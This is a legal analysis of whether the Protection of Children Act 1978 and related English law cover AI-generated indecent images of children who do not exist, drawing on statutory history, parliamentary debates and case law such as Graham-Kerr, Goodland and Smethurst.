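# Does the Protection of Children Act 1978 cover AI-generated indecent images that show no real child?

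## The offences and how AI image generators work

The Protection of Children Act 1978 is the main statute against indecent photographs of children in England and Wales. The Act makes it a crime to take, make, distribute, show or advertise them. Since 1995 it has also covered pseudo-photographs, meaning images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. Artificial intelligence (AI) programs can now produce such images on request, including images of children who never existed.

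Official and academic sources differ on how clearly the 1978 Act covers images that show no real child. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) states that creating, possessing or distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is already illegal. Childlight (2025), a child-safety research institute, reviewed the same law and found that it covers pseudo-photographs well in general but is "silent" on fictitious children. It recommended legislation to settle the point.

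This report covers the law of England and Wales. Scotland has a parallel offence in section 52 of the Civic Government (Scotland) Act 1982, which defines a pseudo-photograph in nearly identical words. The equivalent law in Northern Ireland is the Protection of Children (Northern Ireland) Order 1978. Parliament added pseudo-photographs to all three laws in 1994.

### What Parliament prohibited in 1978

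The Act received Royal Assent on 20 July 1978 and came into force a month later. Its long title gives two purposes: to stop people exploiting children "by making indecent photographs of them", and to punish anyone who distributes, shows or advertises the pictures. A child meant a person under 16. A photograph included the negative, and the Act also covered film and video. The wording presupposed a real child with an actual age. Where age was in dispute, the court had to decide from the evidence as a whole whether the person "was then under the age of 16".

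Parliament's earlier test for pornography, in the Obscene Publications Act 1959, requires a prosecutor to prove that the material tends to deprave and corrupt the people likely to encounter it. For photographs of children, Parliament chose the much lower threshold of "indecent", and the jury decides whether the picture offends recognised standards of propriety. *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making*, an academic article on how these offences have come to overlap, cites *R v Stamford* (1972), in which the court placed indecency and obscenity at opposite ends of one scale.

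The long title suggests why the lower test, indecency, suited this Act. The deprave-and-corrupt test concerns the effect on the viewer. If the aim is to protect the child in front of the camera, the wrong is complete once somebody takes the photograph, whatever its effect on later viewers. A jury can judge a picture indecent by looking at it, so the indecency test works just as well on a picture with no child behind it, a consequence nobody in 1978 had reason to consider. The Act's stated purpose of preventing the exploitation of children is harder to apply to such a picture.

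### The offences in section 1

In its current form, section 1 of the 1978 Act makes it an offence to:

- take an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child, permit someone else to take one, or make one
- distribute or show such images
- possess them with a view to distributing or showing them, or to someone else doing so
- publish an advertisement likely to convey that the advertiser distributes or shows them, or intends to.

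"Distributing" has a wider meaning in the Act than in everyday use. A person distributes an image by parting with possession of it to someone else, or by exposing or offering it for someone else to acquire. Payment is not required, and an offer counts even if nobody accepts it. "Making" is wider still, as the courts have held that it means causing an image to exist, which includes downloading a copy of an image that somebody else produced.

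A person charged with distributing, showing, or possessing with a view to distribution has a defence if they prove that they had a legitimate reason, or that they had not seen the images and had no cause to suspect that they were indecent. Section 1 gives neither defence to a person charged with taking or making, and making is the charge that most naturally fits someone who generates an image with AI. Sections 1A and 1B contain separate exceptions, the first for certain couples. Every prosecution under the Act needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, so much depends on the prosecutor's judgment when conduct falls within the words of section 1 but seems not to deserve a trial.

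### Changes from 1988 to 2026

The 1978 Act did not criminalise keeping indecent photographs purely for private use. Parliament made simple possession an offence in 1988, through section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act. The offence had the two defences already described and a third, for a person who received the image without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making* argues that putting possession in a separate Act began a long confusion between offences, and that Parliament should have amended the 1978 Act instead.

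By the early 1990s police and child-safety campaigners feared that a law written for film would not cover digital pictures. Parliament responded with section 84 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, which took effect on 3 February 1995. It extended "photograph" to include computer data that could be converted into a photograph, and added the verb "to make" to section 1 of the 1978 Act. It also added the term "pseudo-photograph" for an image that appears to be a photograph, "whether made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever".

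The same section added a rule about age, because a computer-generated person has no actual age. If a pseudo-photograph gives the impression that the person shown is a child, the court must treat it as showing a child. This applies even if some of the physical characteristics are an adult's, provided the predominant impression is of a child.

For many years, pseudo-photographs were in practice doctored photographs, made by splicing two pictures together or retouching a picture of an adult to make them look younger. Parliament had also meant to cover computer-generated images, but *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making* points out that most of these still looked like drawings or renderings and so did not "appear to be a photograph". AI can now generate images that do. The statutory wording that now matters most is more than thirty years old, but it had little practical effect for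 most of that time.

Two amendments have widened the 1978 Act, according to the notes to section 7. Since 1 May 2004 a child has meant anyone under 18, which brought in photographs of 16- and 17-year-olds. Since 8 July 2008 the Act has also covered derived images, such as a tracing that comes from a photograph but does not look like one. A drawing from imagination is not a derived image, however lifelike the subject, because it has no source picture.

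Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which was aimed at drawings of that kind, made it an offence to possess a prohibited image of a child. The offence covers non-photographic images and has a narrower test than indecency. An AI-generated picture in the style of a cartoon and one in the style of a photograph therefore fall under different statutes, even if the same program produced both.

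The latest offence, which deals with software, is in section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Section 72 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a CSA image-generator, which is a thing made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The offence takes effect only when the Secretary of State makes regulations under the Act's commencement section, and it was still not in force in August 2026.

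### Maximum sentences

The table gives the maximum prison term for conviction on indictment, which in practice means conviction in the Crown Court. It leaves out prohibited images, which carry separate penalties under the 2009 Act.

| Offence | Where it is found | Maximum when created | Maximum now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking, making, distributing, showing, possessing with a view to distribution, or advertising indecent photographs or pseudo-photographs | 1978 Act, section 1 | 3 years | 10 years |
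| Possessing an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph | Criminal Justice Act 1988, section 160 | A fine, in the magistrates' court only | 5 years |
| Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering a CSA image-generator | Sexual Offences Act 2003, section 46A | 5 years | 5 years, once in force |

Possession was at first punishable only by a fine of up to £2,000, and in 1994 Parliament added up to six months' imprisonment. The Criminal Justice and Court Services Act 2000 set the current maximum penalties for making and possession. By then, home internet access had made the images far easier to obtain and collections far larger.

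The 1978 Act sets the same maximum sentence for photographs and pseudo-photographs. A person who generates a single image and saves it may have committed two offences, making and possession. The maximum sentence for making is twice that for possession, so the sentence a defendant faces can depend heavily on which offence the prosecutor charges.

### How a text-to-image model produces a picture

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description into a picture. Its developers train it on captioned pictures, often hundreds of millions of them. In a common design, the diffusion model, the training process adds random visual noise to each picture, like the speckle on an untuned television, and the model estimates what noise was added. After each attempt, the process slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve its next estimate. Over many repetitions, these numbers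 come to reflect general patterns, such as how light falls across a face or what tends to appear in pictures captioned "lighthouse". The finished model consists of these numbers rather than a collection of the training pictures.

To produce a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, guided at each stage by the written description. Different starting noise gives a different picture from the same words. The model can combine patterns it has learned, so it can produce a picture of a lighthouse in a desert even if its training collection contained none. It can also produce what looks like a photograph of a face that belongs to nobody. Models have sometimes reproduced a training picture almost exactly, mostly where the collection contained many duplicates of it, but usually the result is not made from any single photograph.

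### An altered photograph, a copied likeness and a wholly synthetic image

"AI-generated" is too loose a term for the legal questions, because it covers at least three situations.

Sometimes a person alters a photograph of a real child, by hand in an editing program or with an AI tool. Investigators may be able to identify the child in the source photograph. The result is a pseudo-photograph if it looks like a photograph, and otherwise it is likely to be a derived image, because it was still made from one. Parliament amended the 1978 Act with this sort of case in mind, and AI changes only how fast the alteration can be made and how much skill it takes.

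In other cases someone adapts a model to reproduce a real child's likeness, by training an existing model further on a smaller set of pictures so that its output resembles them. According to the Home Office factsheet, offenders have adapted models using the likeness of specific children, and also using large quantities of abuse imagery, and have sold the adapted models to others. The factsheet reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity that finds CSAM online and works to have it removed, came across a webpage linking to models of 128 named victims. Such a model produces an image without anyone editing a photograph, but the child in the image is real, and people who know the child may recognise them.

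A wholly synthetic image depicts no identifiable real child and was not made by altering a photograph of one. This definition does not take account of training data, so a model trained partly on photographs of real abuse can still produce a wholly synthetic image. The children in those photographs have a serious complaint about the training, but they do not appear in the resulting image. An observer cannot always tell a wholly synthetic image from a copied likeness by eye, since both may look equally real to anyone who does not know the child.

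Childlight's doubt about fictitious children applies only to wholly synthetic images. The factsheet distinguishes less sharply between these and other AI-generated images. It calls an AI-generated image most likely a pseudo-photograph, and the first reason it gives for why AI-generated CSAM harms real children is that images can feature them. That reason does not apply to wholly synthetic images. The factsheet's other reasons, that offenders use AI imagery to groom and blackmail children and that it normalises abuse, could still apply.

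On the wording alone, the Home Office has the stronger argument. The definition of a pseudo-photograph depends on appearance and does not mention a real child, and the age rule depends on the impression the image conveys. A defendant's best reply is probably that the age rule refers to "the person shown", and a wholly synthetic image shows no person. But Parliament wrote the rule for pictures in which the apparent child might be an adult or a composite, so it had already accepted that an image could count as showing a child when no such child had been in front of a camera.

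## Family photographs: Graham-Kerr and the limits on the offence

A parent who photographs a two-year-old in the bath and sends the picture to the child's grandmother has taken and distributed a photograph of a child. Section 1 of the 1978 Act lists both acts, so why is this not a crime?

The Act has no exemption for family photographs. The current text, which legislation.gov.uk publishes as *Indecent photographs of children*, contains exceptions for certain couples and for people investigating crime, but none for parents or relatives, or for pictures kept within the family. A parent who takes an ordinary family photograph commits no offence because the picture is not indecent. All the offences in section 1 depend on the word "indecent", which the Act does not define.

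Family photographs therefore have only as much protection as the indecency test gives them. If a jury found the bath picture indecent, the parent could still argue that they had a legitimate reason for sending it, but would have no such defence to a charge of taking it.

### What Parliament heard about family snapshots in 1978

Parliament knew that parents were worried. Professor Ivor Mills had warned in a letter to *The Times* in February 1978 against a law that would expose normal parents to prosecution or, worse, to blackmail. In the Lords' Second Reading debate, a supporter of the Bill, apparently its sponsor Baroness Faithfull, quoted the letter and replied that a definition of indecency by the judge Lord Reid would keep parents' pictures of children in the garden or on the beach outside the law (Hansard, *HL Deb 05 May 1978 vol 391 cc535-80*, 1978).

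According to Hansard's record of the committee stage, *HL Deb 18 May 1978 vol 392 cc536-80* (1978), Lord Reid had said that indecency includes anything an ordinary, decent person would find "shocking, disgusting, and revolting". This definition covers only what indecency includes and sets no outer limit, so a jury could find a picture indecent without finding it revolting.

Lord Wigoder, who was content for the Bill to pass, warned in committee that some distinguished judges had even called any photograph of the naked body indecent. He gave the example of a man on a beach photographing his wife just as a naked child wandered in front of the lens.

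Lord Beaumont of Whitley proposed an amendment to write two limits on indecency into the statute. A photograph would not be indecent merely because somebody in it was undressed. It would be indecent only if making it had harmed a child who appeared in it, physically or psychologically, or might reasonably be expected to have done so. Neither limit is in the Act. The second would have mattered a great deal for AI-generated images, because a wholly synthetic image shows no real child who could have been harmed in making it.

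The Home Office minister, Lord Harris of Greenwich, gave the fullest assurance at Third Reading (Hansard, *HL Deb 28 June 1978 vol 394 cc325-51*, 1978). He argued that the indecency test already separated offensive photographs from innocent ones, and recalled judicial authority that simple nakedness in a child is not indecent. He said ordinary parents would not be "in the least vulnerable" over pictures from the beach or the garden. He was content to rely on the Director of Public Prosecutions to refuse consent to prosecute somebody who took an indecent photograph by accident.

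A minister's assurance does not bind a jury. Lord Harris said that innocent photographs included those showing "a clinical rather than a prurient approach" by the photographer, and he did not think anyone could separate indecency from its context. Ten years later, the Court of Appeal contradicted part of this assurance by ruling that the photographer's approach is irrelevant.

### Why the photographer's motive does not count

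In *R v Graham-Kerr* (1988), a man had photographed a seven-year-old boy at a naturist swimming pool. According to Revision World, a student revision site, the trial judge let the jury hear evidence of the man's motives, and the jury convicted him. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because motive had no bearing on whether the photograph was indecent. By contrast, the site says a defendant's motives are relevant to indecent assault.

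The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, states the rule more broadly, saying that the circumstances in which somebody came to take the photograph are also irrelevant. The jury has to decide whether the photograph is indecent, which is a separate matter from the defendant's conduct.

The photographer's motive does not affect whether a picture is indecent, which can help or hurt a defendant. A stranger who photographs a child on a beach has not committed this offence if the picture itself is unremarkable, however bad his motive. Good intentions are no defence for a parent if a jury finds the picture indecent. The bath picture is lawful because of what it looks like, so it would be equally lawful if a lodger had taken it.

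In practice a jury may still hear about motive. In *Fox v R* (2009), a Court of Appeal case, two mothers had arranged for a photographer to take pictures of their young daughters. The prosecution charged him with taking indecent photographs and with causing the girls to engage in sexual activity, an offence for which his purpose was relevant. To prove that purpose, it relied on a notebook and other items from his van. The rule in *Graham-Kerr* therefore depended on the jurors using this evidence for the sexual activity charges and ignoring it for the photograph charges.

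### How a jury decides

The standard of indecency comes from *R v Stamford* (1972). A case digest for *Regina v Collier* summarises *Stamford* as setting an objective test that jurors are well placed to apply without expert evidence. The Crown Prosecution Service, citing *R v Neal* (2011), cautions that jurors should not simply apply their own subjective views. A juror who dislikes all pictures of undressed children has to ask what right-minded people in general would think.

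Judges keep some control over whether a photograph is found indecent. In *Fox*, the Court of Appeal pointed out that a jury may find a photograph indecent only if it is capable of being indecent. The court thought it "very doubtful" whether one of the pictures of the younger children reached that threshold, but did not have to decide because it quashed both photograph convictions for a different reason. Each charge named one photograph, but the trial judge had told the jurors that they could convict if any picture in the relevant album was indecent, so different jurors might have had different pictures in mind.

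The child's age is relevant to whether a photograph is indecent. In *R v Owen* (1988), a professional photographer had taken a picture of a 14-year-old girl who wanted to become a model and looked older than she was. The judge said he would direct the jury to take her age into account. The photographer then pleaded guilty and appealed, but the Court of Appeal upheld the direction. A pose that would be unremarkable in a photograph of an adult may therefore be indecent in a photograph of a child.

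Jurors also judge age for themselves. The Independent's *Jury can decide age of child in indecent photograph* (1997) reports *R v Land*, in which the Court of Appeal held that the prosecution did not need a paediatrician to prove that a photograph showed a child. The court also held that the judge did not have to tell the jury that the defendant must have known the person's age.

*Owen* needs some adjustment for a wholly synthetic image, because a synthetic figure has only an apparent age. A real girl of 14 who looks 19 is a child under the Act, and a jury can learn her true age from other evidence, whereas a synthetic figure who looks 19 is not a child. If the figure looks like a child, the jury presumably has to estimate its age, because a picture may be indecent if it shows a teenager but not if it shows a toddler.

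### Lawful activities and changing standards

One argument for the bath picture is that bathing a child is lawful. The Court of Appeal rejected a version of that argument in *Regina v Hashim Hussain* (2022). A jury in Manchester had convicted Hussain of taking, making and possessing indecent videos of two girls, aged 16 and 17. The videos showed sexual activity, which the prosecution had not alleged was non-consensual.

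His counsel argued that the law had become anomalous. The original age limit of 16 had matched the age of consent. Since Parliament raised the limit to 18, a person may commit an offence by filming something that the people in the film may lawfully do. Counsel therefore argued that the *Stamford* test was no longer right where a picture showed lawful activity.

The court refused permission to appeal because it saw no basis for reading "indecent" as "unlawful". It said that any anomaly was for Parliament to correct, but doubted that there was one, because children of 16 and 17 may need protection from their own decisions and other people can easily circulate a recording for the rest of a child's life. Counsel had pointed out that people film sexual activity far more often now than in 1972. The court replied that the *Stamford* direction already allows for changing standards, because jurors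 apply those of their own day.

That flexibility carries some risk for parents, because standards can become stricter as well as looser. History Today's *A Picture of Innocence?* argues that they did become stricter for family photographs. Its example is a dispute involving the newsreader Julia Somerville, her daughter and her partner, Jeremy Dixon. The article points out that thousands of older family pictures show children playing unclothed in suburban gardens, and that nobody thought them unusual.

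According to the article, most families in the days of film sent their photographs to a commercial processor, which was the first to judge them. Some firms refused to develop any photograph of a naked child, while others relied on their staff's gut feelings, and firms sometimes referred pictures to the authorities. A family could then have to deal with the law, social workers and psychiatrists. The indecency test gives parents a good answer at trial but does not prevent an investigation.

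### The human-rights challenge in Smethurst

In *R v Smethurst* (2001), the defendant argued that the offence of making indecent photographs was incompatible with his rights to private life and freedom of expression under Articles 8 and 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's digest *R v John Smethurst* (2001) records that the Court of Appeal rejected both arguments because the need to protect children from exploitation justified the offence.

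That reason is strong when the photograph shows a real child. A defendant who generated a wholly synthetic image could reply that nobody exploited the child in the picture, because that child does not exist. The reasons in *Hussain* have the same limitation, since a child who does not exist needs no protection from her own decisions and will not suffer if the picture circulates. A court could still uphold the offence on other grounds, such as the use of synthetic images to groom real children, but it would need evidence for them. *Smethurst* therefore makes a human-rights defence difficult but does not rule it out for wholly synthetic images.

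### The limits in the statute

If a picture is indecent, the defendant has to look elsewhere in the Act. The table shows which charges each limit can answer.

| Limit | Charges it covers | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate reason, section 1(4)(a) | Distributing, showing, or possessing with a view to either | The defendant must prove the reason |
| Lack of knowledge, section 1(4)(b) | Distributing, showing, or possessing with a view to either | The defendant must prove that they had not seen the images and neither knew nor had cause to suspect that they were indecent |
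| Marriage or enduring relationship, section 1A | Taking, making, distributing, showing, or possessing with a view to distributing or showing | The defendant must prove the relationship and that the partner was at least 16; further conditions then apply |
| Crime investigation and certain public bodies, section 1B | Making | The defendant must prove that they made the image for one of the listed purposes |
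| Consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, section 1(3) | Every offence under the Act | The prosecution must have consent before it begins |

A person charged with advertising indecent photographs can rely only on the last of these. The separate offence of simple possession also requires the Director's consent and has its own version of section 1A.

### Legitimate reason and lack of knowledge

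Lord Harris explained in 1978 that the legitimate-reason defence was for necessary uses of clearly objectionable photographs. He had in mind the police, the courts, the Home Office and researchers. The judge Lord Scarman thought it might also help a parent. He preferred "legitimate reason" to the more familiar "reasonable excuse" because a parent with a good reason for keeping a photograph should not have to sound as if they were making excuses.

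The Act does not define "legitimate reason". In *Atkins v DPP* and *Goodland v DPP* (2000), which the High Court heard together, the defence involved a claim of research into child pornography. The court treated whether a reason was legitimate as purely a question of fact in each case.

This defence also applies to wholly synthetic images. Section 1(4) expressly mentions pseudo-photographs, and a police trainer may have as good a reason for showing a synthetic image as for showing a photograph. But the defence concerns the defendant's purpose in distributing the image, so the absence of a real child probably would not qualify as a reason.

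The defence of lack of knowledge also applies to pseudo-photographs. The LCCSA's *R v Edward John C* (2004) concerned the equivalent defence to simple possession of an indecent pseudo-photograph. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant should be acquitted if he proved that he had not seen the image and neither knew nor had cause to suspect that it was an indecent photograph of a child. A mistaken belief that a picture came from an AI program would not be enough, because section 1(4)(b) requires the defendant to have been unaware that the images were indecent. A person can know that an image is indecent while believing it to be synthetic.

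Parliament chose not to apply either defence to the offence of taking. Lord Wigoder wanted to extend the first defence to police photographers who record evidence of a crime and doctors who illustrate a textbook. Lord Harris replied that letting people use existing photographs was very different from letting them use children to produce new ones, and the Lords rejected the amendment. Lord Harris was assuming a child in front of the camera, but the exclusion now also covers making an image, even if no child was involved.

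### Marriage and enduring relationships

Section 1A is the limit that depends most clearly on a real person. Parliament added it in 2004, when it raised the age limit. Without it, a husband who photographed his 17-year-old wife with her consent could have committed an offence.

The couple must be married, be civil partners, or live together as partners in an enduring family relationship. The picture may show the young person alone or with the defendant, but nobody else. If there is evidence that the young person consented to the taking or making of the picture, or that the defendant reasonably believed so, the prosecution must disprove it. On a charge of distributing or showing, the prosecution must prove that the defendant distributed or showed the picture to somebody other than the young person. On a charge of possession with a view to distribution, there must be evidence both that the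 young person consented and that the defendant did not plan to show the picture to others.

The courts have applied the relationship requirement in the section 1A exception as it is worded. In the Court of Appeal case *Regina v D.M* (2011), a jury had convicted a 23-year-old man of making indecent photographs of a 17-year-old, and he received a conditional discharge. The LCCSA's *R v DM* (2011) records that he took the photographs after a one-night stand and that the Court of Appeal agreed that section 1A did not apply. The exception for photographs may therefore not apply even when two people can lawfully have sex.

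The amendment notes to the *Protection of Children Act 1978* show that Parliament extended the section 1A defence to pseudo-photographs in April 2010. The extension makes sense for a couple who edit a photograph of one of them, and it could apply to an AI-generated picture with the partner's likeness. It cannot apply to a wholly synthetic image, because the defendant has to prove that the picture was of a person aged 16 or 17 with whom they had the required relationship, and a synthetic image shows no real person. The Act treats the figure in such an image as a child, but has no provision for treating it as a consenting partner.

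It is a little odd that a man can have a complete defence if he makes an indecent photograph of his real 17-year-old partner with her consent, but has none if he generates a similar picture of a 17-year-old who does not exist. This is probably because section 1A protects a couple's private life, and the generated picture involves no couple. The section is not a general exception for private use like the one the Supreme Court of Canada has recognised.

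### Crime investigation

Section 1B gives a defence to people who have to copy an indecent image to deal with it. A network administrator who finds one on a company server, for example, may need to save a copy as evidence. The defence covers making an image when necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings anywhere in the world. It also covers members of the intelligence services who need to make an image for their work and, since October 2023, Ofcom staff and others assisting with its online safety functions.

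As worded, section 1B provides a defence to a charge of making an indecent photograph, but not to a charge of taking one. So the police photographer in Lord Wigoder's example, who takes an original picture as evidence, still appears to depend on the prosecutor's good sense to avoid being charged.

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the National Police Chiefs' Council says that prosecutors assessing the defence consider how the person found the image, how quickly they reported it, whether they stored it securely, and whether they made only the copies they needed. People who appoint themselves as investigators can expect prosecution.

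None of this requires the image to show a real child. An investigator often cannot tell at first whether a picture is synthetic, and needs to preserve it either way. The difficulty is with people who generate new images to test an AI program's safeguards. The memorandum deals mainly with people who come across existing images, whereas a tester may have to produce one to find out whether the program can. A tester could argue that producing the image was necessary to prevent crime, but would be relying on an untested reading of section 1B and would have to prove the point at trial.

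Parliament has since provided another route, a technology testing defence. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* states that the Secretary of State can permit suitable organisations to possess CSA image-generators for purposes such as testing. A UK Parliament memorandum on the Bill explains that regulations may give authorised testers defences to the relevant offences, because developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail unless they can test them.

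### The Director's consent

Several peers regarded the Director's consent as the main protection for innocent people. Lord Beaumont said none of them would have let the Bill through without it. But he objected to relying on it, because a law should not make innocent people guilty of an offence and then leave them to hope that nobody prosecutes.

The Director's consent is now a less personal safeguard than that debate suggests, because any Crown Prosecutor can give it. In *R v Walker* (2016), the Court of Appeal held that a prosecutor who decides on a charge and notifies the police has given consent, even if there is no separate record of it, so consent is in effect part of the ordinary decision to charge. The Crown Prosecution Service also tells its prosecutors that the public interest will usually require prosecuting an adult suspect.

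The requirement applies unchanged to wholly synthetic images, and a prosecutor could take the absence of a real child into account. But the guidance does not encourage leniency on that ground. It states that the law applies equally to photographs and pseudo-photographs, regardless of how they were made.

The guidance takes a more cautious approach to suspects who are children. Prosecuting a child for making an indecent image of themselves is highly unlikely to be in the public interest. It may also be legally impossible, because under the rule in *R v Tyrrell* (1894) a law that protects a class of people does not normally criminalise its own victims. That rule does not fit a 15-year-old who generates a wholly synthetic image, because the 15-year-old does not appear in the image and it has no victim within the protected class. Under the guidance, prosecutors should consider children's use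 of AI as part of the public interest test, so whether to prosecute is at their discretion.

### A synthetic picture of a child in the bath

Suppose somebody generates a picture of a child who does not exist, and it looks exactly like the parent's snapshot. If the real snapshot is not indecent, is the generated one?

A juror might treat a family snapshot differently from a synthetic picture because parents have an obvious innocent reason to keep the snapshot, which is to remember their child at that age. A synthetic picture doesn't record a real occasion, so the juror may wonder why anyone would want it and may find the likely answers disturbing.

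*Graham-Kerr* prevents the juror from reasoning in that way, because the reason for creating a picture is a motive and the lack of a real occasion is a circumstance of its creation. Anything in the snapshot that makes it look innocent, such as the bath toys or the child's expression, also appears in the synthetic version. Under current law, the two pictures should receive the same verdict, and nakedness alone should not make either of them indecent.

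The same rule works against a defendant whose synthetic picture is plainly indecent. The absence of a real child, his most natural argument, is also a fact about how the picture was made, so it cannot make the picture any less indecent. It may help him only with the prosecutor's decision whether to charge or on sentence.

An innocent-looking synthetic picture is unlikely to reach a jury by itself. Prosecutors normally decide on charges from a written police description, and the guidance allows them to leave borderline images unresolved where a suspect has many others. The harder case is a picture of this kind in a collection of clearly indecent ones. If the prosecutor charges it separately, under *Fox* the jury must judge it without regard to the rest of the collection.

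## Two photographs taped together: Goodland and the test of appearance

A wholly synthetic image has no source photograph, so it is neither a photograph nor a derived image. The 1978 Act covers it only if it is a pseudo-photograph. The main case on the meaning of that term, Goodland, involved photographs cut and taped together without a computer.

Bristol Magistrates' Court convicted a man named Goodland of making an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child. According to a case note by the law firm Swan Turton, he had taped a small piece of a nude photograph of a young woman to a larger photograph of a clothed girl aged about ten. The tape worked as a hinge, so a viewer could fold the piece over part of the girl's picture or turn it back. Neither photograph was illegal on its own.

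Goodland appealed to the High Court. Lord Justice Simon Brown and Mr Justice Blofeld gave judgment on 8 March 2000, according to the case digest *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions; Goodland v Director of Public Prosecutions*. They allowed his appeal because a pseudo-photograph has to appear to be a photograph, and this item, which was obviously two photographs taped together, did not.

Swan Turton adds that a photocopy of the item might have been a pseudo-photograph, even though it would plainly not have looked like a genuine photograph. The court did not need to decide this, so the point would not bind a later court, but it is a useful guide to the definition. Photocopying would only have turned two pieces of paper into one flat picture, without changing who was in the pictures or where they came from. If that could make the difference between lawful and unlawful, the definition depends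 on what the finished picture looks like.

Goodland's prosecution failed even though the girl in his picture was real. Since 2008 a prosecutor might argue that such an item is a derived image. The case also brought criticism of the Director of Public Prosecutions for consenting to "pitiful" prosecutions, in which a defendant might receive only a small fine but would have to register with the police for five years. In 1978 peers had relied on the requirement for the Director's consent to keep such cases out of court, but it did not stop Goodland's, and he had to rely on the wording of the definition.

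### What Parliament meant to catch in 1994

Ministers were concerned with more sophisticated images than Goodland's collage. In a written answer on 7 December 1993, David Maclean, for the Home Office, proposed to extend the law to "simulated child pornography manufactured on computer" (Hansard, 1993). The following month, the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, opened the Commons debate on the Bill and promised that it would leave "no legal loophole" for people who used computers to create indecent images of children (Hansard, 1994).

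Earl Ferrers, a Home Office minister, gave the Lords a slightly fuller account on 23 February. According to Hansard (1994), he said the Bill would "extend" the law to cover simulated material made on a computer, and would "clarify" the law on other material stored on one. The verbs suggest that the government thought the existing Act probably covered a scanned photograph but not a simulated one. Ministers therefore knew that they were adding a new kind of picture to the Act, as well as updating its definition of a photograph.

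In an exchange on 10 February, the Northern Ireland MP David Trimble credited the proposals to a campaign by the backbencher Ann Winterton, MP for Congleton (Hansard, 1994). He complained that they did not extend to Northern Ireland, although computer material could easily cross from one part of the kingdom to another. In April the Commons added the same definition and age rule to the Northern Ireland legislation (Hansard, 1994). Six days after the change took effect in England and Wales, Maclean told the Commons that the law now covered "computer-simulated images" (Hansard, 1995).

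None of these statements addresses whether a simulated child had to be based on a real one. "Simulated" is a natural word for a computer-generated child, and "manufactured on computer" suggests a picture made from scratch. But the software of the time could not produce a convincing photograph of an invented person. Akdeniz (1997), in *The Regulation of Pornography and Child Pornography on the Internet*, gave the example of a child's face placed on another body. Most members of Parliament probably imagined the same kind of image.

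Akdeniz also identified a practical reason for the change, which applies however the picture was made. A person accused of possessing indecent photographs might claim that they were computer fakes, and the prosecution might find it impossible to prove that real children had been involved. Covering both kinds of picture removed that defence. The problem is more serious now than in 1997 because a claim that a realistic picture is synthetic is now entirely plausible. The Crown Prosecution Service also warns prosecutors that technology exists to make real photographs look AI-generated, which an offender could use to disguise a record of real abuse.

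A court might not look at any of these debates. Under the House of Lords decision in *Pepper v Hart*, judges may use a minister's statement to interpret an Act only if the statement is clear and the Act is ambiguous, obscure or leads to an absurd result. The ministers' statements give the prosecution some support on wholly synthetic images, but they are too general to settle the question if the Act's text does not.

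### Applying section 7 to a wholly synthetic image

Suppose someone uses an AI program to produce a picture of a child who does not exist, and saves it. The picture is realistic enough to pass for a photograph. The definitions in section 7 of the *Protection of Children Act 1978* determine whether it is an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child, and they can be applied in four steps.

1. Is it an image? Section 7(7) covers an image made by any method, so it does not matter that AI image generators did not exist in 1994. The saved file counts as well as the picture on the screen, because section 7(9) includes data that a computer can convert into an indecent pseudo-photograph.
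2. Does it appear to be a photograph? Goodland's item failed at this step. A photorealistic image passes it almost by definition.
3. Does it give the impression that "the person shown is a child"? If so, section 7(8) requires the court to treat the image as showing a child "for all purposes of this Act". A predominant impression is enough.
4. Is it indecent? The jury applies the same test as for a family photograph. If the answer is yes, section 7(3) makes the picture an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child, which is what section 1 prohibits.

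None of these steps requires the prosecutor to prove who the child is, or that the child exists. The first is hardly ever in dispute, and the jury can decide the last three by looking at the picture.

Section 7(6) defines a child as a person under 18, but makes that definition expressly "subject to subsection (8)". Parliament therefore gave the rule about impressions priority where the two conflict, so the person shown in a pseudo-photograph need only look like a child.

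### The argument that a child must be a real person

The defendant's best reply still rests on the phrase "the person shown" in section 7(8). A "person" is ordinarily a human being, and the phrase seems to be meant for pictures that show somebody whose age is the only thing in doubt. On this argument, a picture that shows no real person does not show a child.

The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 gives the argument some support. Its offence of possessing a prohibited image must extend to children who do not exist, because most children in cartoons are imaginary. A defendant could argue that Parliament dealt with imaginary children in a separate Act, 15 years after it had defined pseudo-photographs, and chose a narrower test for them.

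The defendant could also rely on the principle that nobody should be punished except under a clear law. Under *Tuck and Sons v Priester* (1887), which the digest of *Goodland* lists among the cases cited, a court must adopt a reasonable interpretation of a penal provision if it avoids the penalty. Childlight's finding on fictitious children suggests that the doubt has some basis. *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making* also offers a narrower view of what the definition was for. It describes pseudo-photographs as best thought of as digitally manipulated images, which implies that there was something to manipulate.

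These points make a respectable argument, but the text of section 7(8) is a strong answer to it. The subsection applies when the impression conveyed is "that the person shown is a child". That impression can be wrong about whether the person exists as well as about the person's age. A photorealistic portrait of someone who doesn't exist will normally give the impression of a real person, and if that person looks like a seven-year-old, the subsection applies.

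Composite pictures support the same reading. If somebody combines one person's face with another person's body, the resulting figure is neither of those people and does not exist either. Parliament wrote the age rule with such pictures in mind, so it must have used "the person shown" to mean the figure that a viewer sees. A defendant could reply that a composite at least contains parts of real people, but the definition does not require that.

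The comparison with the 2009 Act is weaker than it looks. The Act's chapter on prohibited images, *Images of children*, excludes indecent pseudo-photographs of children from its definition of an image, and for England and Wales it gives "indecent pseudo-photograph" the meaning it has in the 1978 Act. In 2009 Parliament was dealing with pictures that the 1978 Act did not already cover, and it did not change the older definition. Cartoons needed a new offence because they do not look like photographs, and it may have mattered little that their subjects are usually imaginary.

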